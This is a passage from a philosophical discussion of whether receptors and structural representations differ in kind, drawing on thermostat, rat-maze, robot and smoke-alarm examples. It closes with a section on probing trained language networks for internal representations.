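If structural representations and receptors differ only in degree, we would expect them to face the same problems. Nirshberg and Shapiro argue that they do, disagreeing with philosophers who think structural representations solve two problems that receptors can't.

One problem is how a state's content could affect behaviour. In *interventionist* theories of causation, such as James Woodward's, X causes Y if, in some circumstances, changing X without changing anything else that independently affects Y would change Y. For example, we can test whether a light switch controls a lamp by flipping the switch while leaving everything else alone.

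On the receptor theory, what the frog's cell represents depends on the correspondence between its firing and flies. Suppose an experimenter breaks this correspondence by stimulating the cell directly when there is no fly. The frog still snaps, because the firing causes the movement, and the correspondence seems to contribute nothing.

Gerard O'Brien thinks structural representations do better here. Because the bend of a thermostat's strip mirrors the temperature of the room, an engineer only has to connect the strip to the furnace in the right way. But Nirshberg and Shapiro point out that the strip does no better than the frog's cell in the same test. If someone glues the strip to a material that doesn't change shape with temperature, the strip stays in one position but still affects the furnace just as before.

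Gładziejewski and Miłkowski have a better defence. They accept that the structure of an inner map causes an animal's *behaviour*, but claim that the map's similarity to the world causes the animal's *success*. If they are right, making a rat's hippocampal map more or less similar to a maze it has learned should make the rat better or worse at finding food there. They imagine an experiment in which somebody distorts the relations between the rat's place cells. The rat's performance should get worse in proportion to the distortion.

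They add that more similarity helps only up to a point. A map that included everything would require a lot of resources and could overfit, which means matching accidental details of past experience so closely that it predicts new situations badly.

One might object that the similarity between the map and the maze has no causal role. An experimenter can change it only by changing the map or the maze, so it seems simpler to say that the map's structure causes the rat's success. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's answer is easiest to see with two mazes, A and B, that require different routes.

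| Rat's inner map | Actual maze | Route it takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | Finds the food |
| A | B | A | Gets lost |
| B | A | B | Gets lost |
| B | B | B | Finds the food |

Replacing map A with map B always changes the rat's route, but it makes the rat less successful in maze A and more successful in maze B. We therefore can't predict how the rat will do from the map's structure alone. Woodward expects a causal relation to be systematic and to stay fairly stable as background conditions change. The relation between the map's structure and success meets neither condition, but the relation between success and the similarity of map and maze meets both, because the rat finds the food whenever the map fits the maze.

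I find this a convincing account of how similarity can matter. But as Nirshberg and Shapiro reply, it applies just as well to the frog, which does well when the state of the cell corresponds to what is in front of the frog. If the cell fires when there is a fly, the frog gets a meal, and if the cell is silent when there isn't one, the frog saves its effort. If the cell fires when there is no fly, the frog wastes its effort, and if the cell is silent when there is one, the frog misses a meal.

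The frog's success also comes in degrees. In the earlier example, we watched the frog at a thousand moments, and a fly was in front of it at 80 of them. The cell fired at 100 moments, including all 80 when a fly was present. If the experimenter instead scatters 100 firings at random over the thousand moments, about 8 will coincide with a fly. If every strike at a fly succeeds, the frog's catch then falls from 80 to about 8. The cell fires as often as before, so the loss comes from breaking the correspondence between its firing and the flies.

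O'Brien has another reason for preferring structural resemblance. If the strip somehow kept mirroring the temperature after the temperature stopped causing it to bend, the thermostat would still work. O'Brien concludes that the mirroring, rather than the causal link, explains the thermostat's success. Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that Dretske defined indication in terms of probability, not causation. If the strip mirrored the temperature in O'Brien's case, it would still indicate the temperature, so Dretske could explain the thermostat's success just as well.

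None of this quite shows that *content* causes success. Nirshberg and Shapiro admit that a correspondence could explain success even if its being content plays no part in the explanation. Both sides can add, as Dretske does, that the system has the state because of the correspondence. This may or may not make content causally relevant, but structural representations have no advantage over receptors here. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski can still say that relations *between* states matter only in the rat's case, which is how they try to distinguish the two kinds.

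### Whether content is determinate

The other problem is explaining how a state represents one thing and not another. For receptors this is the disjunction problem, since the frog's cell responds to pellets as well as flies. Structural representations face a similar problem. For example, the animal's delays matched the siblings' ages as well as the road. Nirshberg and Shapiro point out that a map with less detail will match more places, and that the bend of a thermostat's strip might mirror pressure as well as temperature.

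This argument presents the structural theorist with a dilemma. One option is to say that a structure represents everything it matches. But then the strip represents pressure and whatever else it matches, as well as temperature, so we can't explain why the furnace comes on by saying that the strip represents temperature. The other option, which O'Brien takes, is to say that how the system uses the structure determines which match counts. This is a sensible reply, but it is also Dretske's reply to the disjunction problem. Structural theorists had hoped that a vehicle's own structure would mostly determine what it represents, and that only receptor theorists would have to rely on use.

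Nirshberg and Shapiro add that structure can't make a system behave appropriately by itself. A strip whose bend follows the temperature won't keep a room warm if someone installs it in a washing machine. It has to be connected to a furnace, and they doubt that resemblance is as central as its supporters claimed once the explanation includes that connection.

Structural theorists do need to appeal to use, but they may not need it as much as receptor theorists do. Only one of the 24 ways of pairing the animal's four states with the four places preserved the order of the distances. If we had to match ten states to ten quantities in order of size, only one of 3,628,800 pairings would work. A detailed structure can therefore rule out many candidates before we consider how the system uses it, so use has to decide only among the rest.

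### Rescuing receptors or losing structural representations

If receptors and structural representations are the same kind of thing, then either both are representations or neither is. The collapse argument doesn't establish which. The conclusion people draw will depend on whether they are already sure that an inner map represents something or that a receptor such as a thermostat's strip represents nothing.

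Nirshberg and Shapiro mostly leave this open. They say that anyone who thinks structural representations meet the job description challenge shouldn't be surprised if receptors meet it too, but that their paper isn't a defence of receptors as such. Morgan thinks both are representations in the sense of being maps that guide behaviour, but that neither is distinctively *mental*.

This distinction is central to Morgan's explanation of where Ramsey went wrong. Ramsey asks whether receptors take part in something like learning or drawing inferences, and finds that they don't. But he accepts a groove that steers a toy car as a structural representation. Morgan thinks Ramsey has applied a demanding, mental standard to receptors and a lenient one to structural representations. Both kinds pass the lenient standard and fail the demanding one. The explanation is plausible, because neither a groove nor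 a thermostat draws inferences.

Ramsey suggested that if the mind contains no structural representations, people may have no beliefs. But if plants have structural representations, finding some in the brain wouldn't be enough to show that people have beliefs. Morgan expects other work in neuroscience to explain memory, planning and mental imagery. Studies suggest that when people remember or imagine something, they reactivate parts of the brain they use in perception, including cells that Ramsey would call receptors.

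Facchin argues the opposite, that structural representations fail the job description challenge along with receptors. In his view, at least some receptors meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions (a match with the target, action guidance, off-line use and error detection). Because he assumes that receptors are mere causal mediators, he concludes that meeting the conditions doesn't make anything a representation.

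The condition about guiding action is the hardest for a receptor to meet, because the system must exploit the match, not just have it. Facchin answers that every working receptor matches its target at least in the timing of its states. Suppose a room warms from 18 to 20 degrees in an hour. For the thermostat to work, the strip must also change from its state for 18 degrees to its state for 20 degrees in that hour. If it has moved to its state for 22 degrees instead, the furnace will do the wrong thing. Facchin takes this to show that the thermostat depends on a relation between the strip's states.

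This seems to redescribe the fact that the strip must be right at both times. Nothing in a simple thermostat registers how long the strip took to move from one state to the other. Each state affects the furnace by itself, so on Shea's account the thermostat isn't exploiting the interval between them.

Morgan and Sprevak's objection to Ramsey also applies to Facchin's conclusion. A receptor that met all four of Gładziejewski's conditions would be unusual, and might be a representation because it met them. To rule this out, Facchin needs an example of something that meets all four but clearly isn't a representation, and he offers a toy one. His argument therefore depends more on that example than on the claim that the two kinds are one.

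### Whether a difference of degree matters

Morgan accepts that receptors and rich inner models differ in degree. Some things are simple receptors even though no sharp line separates them from complex models, just as some people are bald even though no exact number of hairs marks the boundary. Morgan calls this "true, but irrelevant", because the dispute is about which things are representations at all. Morgan sees no reason to think that the amount of structure decides this, and holds that it affects only how *much* something can represent. Ramsey himself says he is willing to count a fairly wide range of things as maps or models, as long as there is a clear explanatory benefit in saying that the system uses them that way.

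Ramsey's objection to comparing receptors with oil lights is that a gauge needs a reader and a map-like structure doesn't. Morgan replies that this assumes the distinction in dispute. If a toy car can exploit the shape of a groove without understanding it, a fly can exploit the match between its neurons and the temperature in the same way. The reply is fair, but it shows only that the lack of a reader is not enough reason to deny that the fly's neurons are representations.

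Morgan is right that having few states doesn't stop something from being a representation. A sign that can read only "open" or "closed" represents whether a shop is open. But a difference of degree can matter if a certain amount of structure makes a new job possible. A map with one dot, unlike a map with several, can't show that one route is shorter than another. If comparing routes is the sort of job that makes something a representation, then the number of dots matters, but only because of what the system can do with them.

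The number of states may also be the wrong thing to compare. A fuel gauge with a thousand positions is in only one at a time, and a driver can read it without considering the others, whereas a road map shows all its dots at once, and the driver uses the distances between them. Nirshberg and Shapiro's springs, from spring1 to springN, are all gauges in this sense, and adding more states doesn't make a gauge into a map. The series is a good argument against O'Brien, who already counts the thermostat's strip as a structural representation, but someone who never thought spring1 was one has no reason to accept the argument's starting point.

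Circadian clocks are harder to classify. Like a gauge, a clock is in only one stage at a time, but each stage causes the next, and a plant's leaves face the sunrise at the right moment only because the intervals between the stages are right. That makes the clock a better candidate for a structural representation than a fuel gauge, even if the gauge has many more states. By the same reasoning, a map of three towns could be a structural representation if an animal used the distances between them to choose where to go, while a very precise thermometer might never be one.

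## Attempts to keep the two kinds apart

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept that the shape of a thermostat's strip structurally resembles the temperature of the room. They still deny that the strip is a structural representation, because they think the thermostat would work just as well without the resemblance. To show this, they imagine altering the strip.

Normally, the strip's shape at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 34 than to its shape at 17. After the alteration, its shape at 33 is closer to its shape at 17, which breaks the structural match. But according to Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, the thermostat will still work as long as the strip takes the new shape only at 33 degrees and that shape puts the furnace into the right state for 33 degrees. By contrast, if someone moves a town's dot to the wrong place on a map, we can no longer use the map to find out how far away the town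 is. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski conclude that a receptor's structural resemblance to its target is "epiphenomenal", meaning that the resemblance exists but doesn't help the receptor function.

### What the altered thermostat shows

Whether the altered thermostat would work depends on its consumer. Suppose the strip bends 17 millimetres at 17 degrees and one more millimetre for each further degree, and the alteration swaps the bends for 18 and 33 degrees. The furnace should be on at 17 and 18 degrees and off at 33 and 34.

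One possible consumer has a separate instruction for each bend. The engineer who alters the strip also swaps the instructions for the two bends. Another possible consumer applies a threshold, turning the furnace on whenever the bend is less than 25 millimetres.

| Room | Bend before | Bend after | Separate responses, after | Threshold, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17° | 17 mm | 17 mm | On | On |
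| 18° | 18 mm | 33 mm | On | Off |
| 33° | 33 mm | 18 mm | Off | On |
| 34° | 34 mm | 34 mm | Off | Off |

The list still works after the alteration. With the threshold, the heating comes on in a hot room and stays off in a cold one. A consumer that compares states would also go wrong. If it took an increase in the bend to mean that the room had warmed, it would conclude that a room going from 18 to 33 degrees had cooled.

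The four bends can be paired with the four temperatures in 24 ways. With a list, all 24 work if the engineer can rewrite the instructions. With a threshold, only 8 work, even if the engineer can choose a different threshold and reverse which side of it turns the furnace on. With the comparing consumer, only 2 work: the one in which the bend always grows as the temperature rises and the one in which it always shrinks.

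Facchin mentions in a note that a real thermostat of this kind has a threshold, because its strip works as a switch. The alteration that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe could therefore easily break a real thermostat, and their example seems poor.

They could reply that the thermostat needs very little of the strip's structure. Swapping the bends for 33 and 34 degrees, or those for 17 and 18, would make no difference. The strip only has to be on one side of the contact when the room is cold and on the other when it is warm, so it only has to indicate cold. The comparing consumer needs the whole order of the bends. This difference seems real, but it is between the consumers, so the same strip could be a receptor in one device and a structural representation in another.

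Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* describes a more general test for whether a system exploits a relation between its states. An experimenter strengthens or weakens the match between the relations among the states and the relations among the things they correspond to, without changing what each state corresponds to. If the system then does better or worse at its task, this is some evidence that it was exploiting the match.

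Artiga applies the test to crickets, which have cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose one such cell fires 50 times as fast with ultrasound as without it, and a drug raises this ratio to 100. The cricket will escape from bats as often as before if the two levels of firing still correspond to the presence and absence of ultrasound. So the cricket doesn't exploit the relation between the two levels.

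Light-sensitive cells in the eye are a harder case, because their activity varies with the intensity of the light. Artiga thinks they fail the test too. We could explain what such a cell does for an animal by listing its levels of activity, the light intensity that goes with each, and the effect of each on other cells, without mentioning any relation between the levels.

But such lists are too easy to produce, since one with an entry for every pair of bends would also describe the comparing thermostat. The distinction depends on whether the mechanism itself handles the states one by one or applies a single rule to the relation between them. It also depends on what the experimenter may change. Scrambling the activity levels of a light-sensitive cell would probably disrupt the cells it drives, unless the experimenter rewired those cells as well. Allowing such rewiring makes it easier to classify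 something as a mere receptor.

The test does give a useful result for the primary visual cortex, which is laid out like a map, with neighbouring cells responding to neighbouring parts of the visual field. One explanation of the layout is that cells with nearby patches of the visual field need strong connections, and short connections use less energy. If that is the only reason for it, moving some of the cells while preserving their inputs and outputs wouldn't make the animal see any worse. Artiga concludes that in that case, the layout isn't a structural representation. By contrast, the rat's place cells aren't laid out like a map, but the rat may well use the relations between them.

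### Control from inside

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also propose distinguishing the two kinds by what controls the system's behaviour. They describe two people crossing a city. One has walked the route many times and reacts to landmarks, turning left at the church, for example. The other has never been there and follows satellite navigation. The city controls what the first walker does, whereas processes inside the navigation system largely control what the second does. They think a system using a receptor is like the first walker and a system using a structural representation is like the second.

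A receptor needn't respond directly to its target. Some bacteria find the oxygen-free water they prefer by following magnetic particles inside them, which respond to magnetic north and not to oxygen. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski still count these particles as receptors because they work by reacting to the surroundings in a useful way.

The two walkers are less different than they seem. The second crossing may look exactly like the first, so a walker who turns right only at the second has to keep count internally. The navigation system reacts to satellite signals to locate its user, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski acknowledge. So the two differ at best in how much of the behaviour depends on what is inside.

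Their clearest case is a system with no senses whose inner process keeps in step with its changing surroundings. Nothing outside causes its states to change, and it succeeds only because its inner process unfolds in the same way as events outside. An observer might still mistake it for a receptor, because its states change as the surroundings do and its behaviour suits them.

No real system could work like this for long, because it couldn't correct its errors. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski therefore expect mixed systems, in which receptors correct an internal model's predictions, as feedback corrects an emulator's. The brain is such a system according to *predictive processing*, a family of theories on which it constantly predicts its sensory input. In a mixed system, receptors and structural representations are different parts with different jobs, so it would be a mistake to ask which kind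 the whole system uses.

A structural representation must be controlled from inside the system, and the system must also exploit a similarity. Control alone isn't enough, since a heart keeps its own rhythm without modelling anything. In Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's account of off-line use, a process inside the system transforms the vehicle, and the wider mechanism uses the results, for example to choose between routes. How useful the results are depends on how closely the process resembles what would happen in the world. Someone who plans a trip on a digital map does all this for a journey that hasn't happened and may never, so it would be hard to describe them as reacting to the journey.

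A system can rely on relations between its states without being controlled from inside. The comparing thermostat uses a relation between two bends, but the room controls everything it does. It therefore meets one of Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's two criteria and fails the other. If both are necessary, it isn't a structural representation. But it isn't much like a simple receptor either, because it computes something that neither bend indicates alone.

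### Off-line use and mental models

Structural representations are appealing largely because people can think off-line, about things that are not present. We can remember last summer, plan next year's holiday, or count the windows of a house while far away from it. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called such tasks "representation-hungry", because it is hard to see how a brain could perform them without something to stand in for what is absent. One might therefore suggest that off-line use separates structural representations from receptors, and also makes them *mental* models.

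Morgan thinks this suggestion conflates two senses of "stand-in". For Clark, a stand-in is something a system can use when the target is absent. For Ramsey, it is something that helps a system deal successfully with a target because it shares the target's structure. A map used together with landmarks to find the way through a town is a stand-in only in Ramsey's sense, because the town is present. Neither sense implies the other, though they fit together naturally, since sharing the target's structure could be what makes something useful in the target's absence.

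Morgan considers adding off-line use to Ramsey's account as a friendly amendment. It would help Ramsey's argument about beliefs and desires, which works only if classical theories posit something mental. But it would also rule out Ramsey's own example of the grooved car.

The amendment would not rule out receptors either. The notion of a receptor does not require that only its usual stimulus can activate it. David Rumelhart and colleagues had already proposed in 1986 that a network might plan using a "mental model", a part that takes in an intended action and predicts what would happen. Mental imagery also seems to reactivate cells that Ramsey would call receptors. Ramsey could stipulate that a receptor is never active off-line, but he could then no longer say that connectionist theories posit only receptors, since connectionists never accepted that restriction.

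Plants whose clocks run for days in the dark are a problem for the other half of the suggestion. They seem to use a structural representation off-line, yet they don't remember or imagine anything. Morgan accepts the objection that a plant "anticipates" the sunrise only in a very loose sense, and takes this to be the reason we need a richer notion. If off-line use is supposed to explain what is special about minds, someone has to say what more demanding sort of off-line use minds involve. Otherwise, structural representations make sophisticated thought possible only as atoms do, without explaining how minds differ from plants.

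This is a good reply to anyone who wants structural representations to be distinctively mental, but Gładziejewski and Miłkowski don't need them to be. They can accept that a plant's clock is a simple structural representation. On their view, structural representations vary in how complex their structure is, how complex the operations on them are, how independent they are of the surroundings, and perhaps how flexibly their consumers use them. They expect human planning and imagination to depend on the most sophisticated ones. Morgan could fairly answer that sophistication would then be what makes a representation distinctively mental. That still leaves open whether a clock running in the dark works in the same way as a thermostat.

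### Gładziejewski's four conditions

Gładziejewski combines several of these ideas into one account, which Facchin regards as the most demanding available. According to Facchin's summary, a vehicle V is a structural representation of a target T, for a system S, only if:

1. V and T are structurally similar.
2. S exploits this similarity to guide its actions towards T.
3. V is decouplable from T.
4. S can detect errors in V.

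Decoupling can be weak or strong. V is *weakly* decoupled from T when no causal chain runs from T to both V and V's consumer. V is *strongly* decoupled from T when T has no causal contact with the whole system. For example, a map is strongly decoupled from the city it shows when a visitor studies it at home.

Gładziejewski takes these conditions from maps, and thinks that anything that satisfies all four works enough like a map to meet the job description challenge.

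Facchin objects that some receptors meet all the conditions. To show that they meet the ones about similarity and action, Facchin relies on the match in timing between a working receptor and its target. Facchin holds that even the vervets' alarm calls exploit such a match, because the calls must come in the same order as the predators.

A reviewer objected that litmus paper, which changes colour with a liquid's acidity, keeps its colour if you take it out and then change the acidity by diluting the liquid. Facchin replies that the paper is now wrong about the liquid, and that dipping it again restores the match. But as with the thermostat, the match in timing adds nothing beyond the paper being right at each moment. The vervets, too, only need each call to be right when they hear it.

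### Robots with decoupled receptors

Facchin gives robots as examples of receptors that meet the decoupling condition. This ought to be the hardest condition for receptors to meet, because a receptor that has lost contact with its target would seem useless.

The simplest example is a vehicle of a type invented by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. It has two light sensors at the front, each connected to the motor on the opposite side. When a light is to its left, only the left sensor responds, so only the right wheel turns and the vehicle swings towards the light. The right sensor isn't in contact with the light, but it contributes to the turn by leaving the left wheel still. Facchin accepts that this isn't a full case of decoupling, because the left sensor is still in contact with the light.

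DidaBots are robots that gather scattered cubes into clusters, although nothing in them represents a cluster. They have proximity sensors on their sides but can't detect anything directly in front of them. A robot that runs into a cube pushes it until a side sensor detects another cube. The robot then turns away and leaves the first cube near the second. Since the robot pushes a cube only while its sensors detect no cubes, Facchin says weakly decoupled receptors control the pushing. The decoupling isn't strong, because the robot is touching the cube.

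Facchin's example of strong decoupling is a robot that Inman Harvey and colleagues built in the 1990s to follow a moving target by sight. They produced its neural network through simulated evolution. When the target was out of view, the robot spun on the spot to find it. The spinning started in a touch receptor that fed its own noisy output back into itself, so it could become active without outside input.

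These examples satisfy the condition as worded, but serve its purpose less well. In the first two, the receptors contribute by being silent, and a silent sensor is still responding to its surroundings. In Harvey's robot, an internal unit does start the behaviour, but that unit is a touch receptor, and the target is something the robot sees. The unit's noise starts a search without standing in for the target, and nothing about the noise matches the target's position or movement. By contrast, a person who plans a trip with a map uses the map to work out something about the absent city.

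Facchin's main example is a robot by Simon Bovet, which is supposed to meet all four conditions. It has a small network for each of its senses and for its motors, and each network contains three groups of units. One group registers the network's current state, and another registers the state the network should be in, given what the other networks are doing. For example, when the robot moves forward, what it sees should expand. The third group responds to the difference between the two states and passes it on to the other networks. These differences drive the motors, so the robot moves only when at least one network registers a difference.

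Bovet and Rolf Pfeifer tested the robot in a T-shaped maze with a reward at one end of the crossbar. A touch on one side indicated which way to turn, and the robot learned to rely on this instead of on what it saw. At the start of each trial, the robot was in a different arm from the reward and had no causal contact with it. A built-in mismatch in the network for its battery level set the robot moving. Facchin concludes that the robot's receptors were strongly decoupled from the reward, guided the robot's actions and detected errors.

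Bovet's robot is the strongest of the cases because it exists and nobody designed it to make a philosophical point. But Gładziejewski's conditions apply to a single vehicle and a single target. In the robot, the errors concern what it should currently be sensing, while the decoupling is from a reward further along the maze. No one group of units clearly meets all four conditions for the same target. Facchin also notes that the robot behaves *as if* it were comparing its input with the output of an emulator, so one could reply that the groups of units together do something that a simple receptor can't.

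### An alarm for heavy smoke

Facchin's toy example starts with an ordinary smoke alarm. Smoke deflects a beam of light onto a sensor, which closes a switch and rings the bell. Suppose fires in the building also produce toxic fumes, which stay near the floor after the fire is out. The alarm is on the ceiling, so it can't detect them.

The solution is to add a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, between the switch and the bell. It charges during a fire and slowly releases the charge afterwards, which keeps the bell ringing. A longer fire produces more charge and more fumes. If a ten-minute fire leaves fumes that take five minutes to clear, and charges the capacitor enough for five minutes of ringing, the bell stops when the air is safe.

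The amount of charge therefore matches the amount of fumes, though neither affects the other. The alarm depends on this match but has no causal contact with the fumes. To meet the condition about errors, Facchin adds a timer that cuts off the bell after a set period, and a metal strip that stops the timer if the room gets hot. If the room stays cool, there was probably no fire and so no fumes, and the device corrects its own mistake when the timer silences the bell. Yet Facchin thinks the capacitor obviously represents nothing and just works as a battery.

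One could reply that the capacitor does represent the fumes, in a very simple way. Facchin answers that the timer and the strip don't change how the capacitor works or what it does in the system. Without them, it wouldn't count as a representation even by Gładziejewski's standards, so Facchin sees no reason why adding them should make it one.

The answer is weaker than it looks, because something can become a representation without any change in how it works. The shadow in Ramsey's example falls the same way whether you sit in it or tell the time by it. Facchin's claim that the capacitor's role doesn't change either is stronger, but it also suggests that the example doesn't meet the condition about errors. The timer and the strip check for heat, not for a mismatch between charge and fumes. If the capacitor leaked after a real fire and the bell stopped too soon, nothing in the device would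 detect the error.

Facchin also answers the complaint that the example relies on intuition, noting that Gładziejewski's comparison with maps does too. If such comparisons can show that something meets the challenge, they should also be able to show that something doesn't.

Another objection is that the capacitor may be a representation because its accuracy makes a causal difference to the alarm's success. Facchin replies that this is also true of a gun's firing pin, since the less the pin's position corresponds to the trigger's, the more the gun fires at random. Facchin adds that overly optimistic beliefs, which are certainly representations, can help people *because* they are false. The firing pin is a good example of something whose accuracy matters although it doesn't seem to represent anything. The optimistic beliefs show at most that a state can be a representation even when accuracy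 isn't what makes it useful. This is hard to reconcile with Facchin's claim that the causal relevance of accuracy is surely necessary for representation.

One might try to save Gładziejewski's account by ruling out matches that hold only over time. Facchin thinks this would be ad hoc and exclude too much. Philosophers who find structural representations in artificial neural networks often locate the match in how the networks react to a series of inputs, not in how the networks are physically arranged.

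The job description challenge may also seem flawed if even structural representations fail it, because a test that nothing can pass is suspect. Facchin replies that input–output representations may still pass. But as Ramsey describes them, those belong to classical theories of computation, so their passing would do little to support the idea that the brain contains maps.

### Five definitions and a dilemma

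Artiga suggests that the two sides have misunderstood each other because they mean different things by "using a structural match", and gives five definitions of the phrase, each stricter than the last.

| What the definition requires | An example that meets it |
|---|---|
| A structural match explains how the system uses its individual states | A cricket's ultrasound cell |
| The system also relies on relations between states matching relations in the world | A bee's learned association |
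| Some component responds to the relation between states | Cells that fire together |
| The system performs various mathematical operations on the states | Finding food by comparing views |
| The system uses the states off-line | A rat's place cells |

By the loosest definition, Morgan and the other critics are right that receptors are structural representations. The next definition excludes the cricket's cell but includes simple learning. A bee that keeps finding nectar in yellow flowers forms a connection between its state for yellow and its state for nectar. Artiga imagines that a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, and the local bees learn to associate pink with nectar. The association will stop helping them when the paint comes off, because the colour had no lasting link with nectar. A bee that has learned about sunflowers will keep finding nectar. So the bees' success depends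 on a relation between their states matching a relation in the world.

The example for the third definition is one hypothesis about how the brain tracks which features belong to the same object. If someone sees a yellow circle and a green square, different cells respond to the colours and the shapes, so something must indicate that yellow goes with the circle. The hypothesis is that cells fire in synchrony when they respond to the same object, and that other cells detect this synchrony. In an experiment by Andreas Kreiter and Wolf Singer, two cells in a macaque's visual cortex fired in synchrony when a single bar crossed the areas they responded to, but not when two separate bars did.

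Synchrony can express only one relation, that two features belong to the same thing, and the fourth definition requires more. Many animals, including bees, seem to remember how the world looked from a place where they found food. They return by moving in ways that reduce the difference between that view and their current one. Researchers disagree about how bees calculate the difference, but all the models that Artiga describes involve several mathematical operations.

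Artiga thinks these definitions present a dilemma for anyone who holds that structural representations are clear cases of representation *because* they exploit a structural match. The first two definitions let in receptors, or connected pairs of receptors. The stricter ones pick out more convincing examples, but perhaps for other reasons. If a rat plans a route to somewhere it can't see, its planning is already good reason to say that it represents the place. Receptors also exploit structure, at least in the loose sense, so structure may not be what makes these examples more convincing.

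This conclusion doesn't quite follow. Off-line use may count as representing only when there is some structure to use. A rat couldn't work out which of two routes is shorter by running through a list of separate responses while the target is absent. Artiga grants that off-line reasoning probably needs a structural match, so a defender could say that the combination of structure and off-line use is what matters.

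Artiga also worries that the added features don't naturally go together. A plant's clock can run off-line without anything in the plant performing varied calculations, and the synchrony mechanism responds to a relation without being used off-line. A definition that requires all the features might therefore combine them arbitrarily. If so, no single distinction separates receptors from structural representations, and there are instead several separate questions about any given system, such as whether anything in it responds to a relation between states and whether it can work off-line.

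### Maps, simulations and analog representation

Facchin also concludes, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, that philosophers have been using one name for different things, and distinguishes the four types listed in the title. Facchin now thinks it was naive to assume that Gładziejewski's account covers them all.

A *structural map* is a single vehicle whose parts are related to one another as the parts of its target are. A map of Europe, for example, is one object with many dots on it. Gładziejewski's four conditions describe structural maps.

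A *structural simulation* is a computation whose steps mirror changes in the target. Its general form is:

o = f(i, s)

Here s is the system's present state, i is an input and o is the resulting state. In Facchin's example of a shop's stock, s stands for 40 shirts, i stands for 3 shirts sold, and f is subtraction, so o is 37, the number of shirts left. The way one state leads to the next resembles the target, though none of the states needs to resemble a pile of shirts. According to Facchin, this is what Ramsey originally meant by a structural representation.

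Facchin reads Artiga's five definitions as successive refinements of a single type, structural spaces. All five concern the relations between vehicles in a set, such as the activation patterns in NETtalk's hidden layer, rather than the parts of one vehicle.

The typology seems to weaken Facchin's earlier argument. To show that a thermostat's strip is structurally similar to temperature, Facchin treated the strip's possible shapes as the items that match different temperatures. But those shapes aren't parts of the strip the way dots are parts of a map. The same is true of the capacitor's levels of charge, so neither device looks like a structural map. The typology thus leaves a fairly clear difference between receptors and maps, but receptors may still be hard to tell apart from other types of structural representation.

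The philosopher Corey Maley instead identifies structural representation with *analog* representation. In Maley's sense, a representation is analog if some physical magnitude in it increases or decreases with the magnitude it represents, whether smoothly or in steps. The column in a mercury thermometer is analog because it gets taller as the temperature rises. A digital display isn't analog, because the numeral "33" doesn't have more of any relevant physical magnitude than "17" does.

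If Maley is right, structural representations differ from others in format. The thermostat's strip has the analog format before the alteration but not after, even if its consumer has a separate response for each bend and works equally well in both cases. Having the format therefore doesn't show that the system exploits it, or that the strip represents anything. Maley's criterion would also group many receptors with maps and exclude some of the programs Ramsey had in mind, because a program can store distances as strings of digits and still use them to plan a route.

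## How to test whether a trained network contains a model

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network and change any of them, which nobody can do with a rat's brain. But a layer may have thousands of units, and training doesn't label what they represent. So the usual first step in looking for a representation is to train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a property of the input or the world from the network's activations.

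Suppose we want to know whether a language network distinguishes nouns from verbs. This takes more than recognising words, since "love" can be either. A researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Collect sentences in which people have marked each word's part of speech.
2. Run them through the trained network and record one layer's activation pattern for each word.
3. Train the probe to predict the part of speech from the pattern, leaving the network's own weights alone.
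4. Test the probe on new sentences.

A *linear* probe is the simplest common kind. For each label, it computes a weighted sum of the activations, as a unit does with its inputs, and picks the label with the highest sum.

If the probe does well, the activations carry information about parts of speech, and a simple rule can extract it. The rest of the network may not extract it, though. A linear probe could also read the temperature of a room from the bend of a thermostat's strip, and Ramsey could accept this while still calling the strip a relay. A receptor is supposed to carry readable information about its target, so a successful probe can't distinguish a receptor from a structural representation.

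### When the probe does the work

A probe might succeed because the probe itself has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, check for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label. For example, "cat" might get label 7 wherever it appears. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

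The results for one layer of ELMo, a language network from 2018, show why this matters. All figures are percentages or differences between them.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech about equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units predicts random labels almost as well, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. Linear probes did slightly worse on ELMo's next layer, at 96.6%, but their selectivity rose to 31.4, perhaps because individual words are harder to identify there.

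Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the contrast between reading a property and learning the task. They think that probing should estimate the *mutual information* between a property T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is our average uncertainty about the property before we see the activations, and H(T | R) is our average uncertainty afterwards. If nouns and verbs are equally common, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the activations always show which one a word is, no uncertainty remains, so they carry 1 bit of information. A more accurate probe generally gives a better estimate of this information, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best probe available, however complex.

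Pimentel and colleagues also point out that processing can't add information, so a network's activations contain no more of it about a word's part of speech than the sentence they were computed from. If information were all that mattered, we could probe the text and ignore the network. But a network can make information easier to extract, and they say that researchers need a better definition of what "easier" means here. This gives researchers a reason to keep using simple probes, though such probes measure how accessible the information is rather than how much there is.

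A proposed alternative is to score a probe by *description length*, roughly the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise a lot gets a worse score. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that this avoids the need to adjust probes until they are selective.

Controls also have to test for the particular shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. To check, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main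 analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

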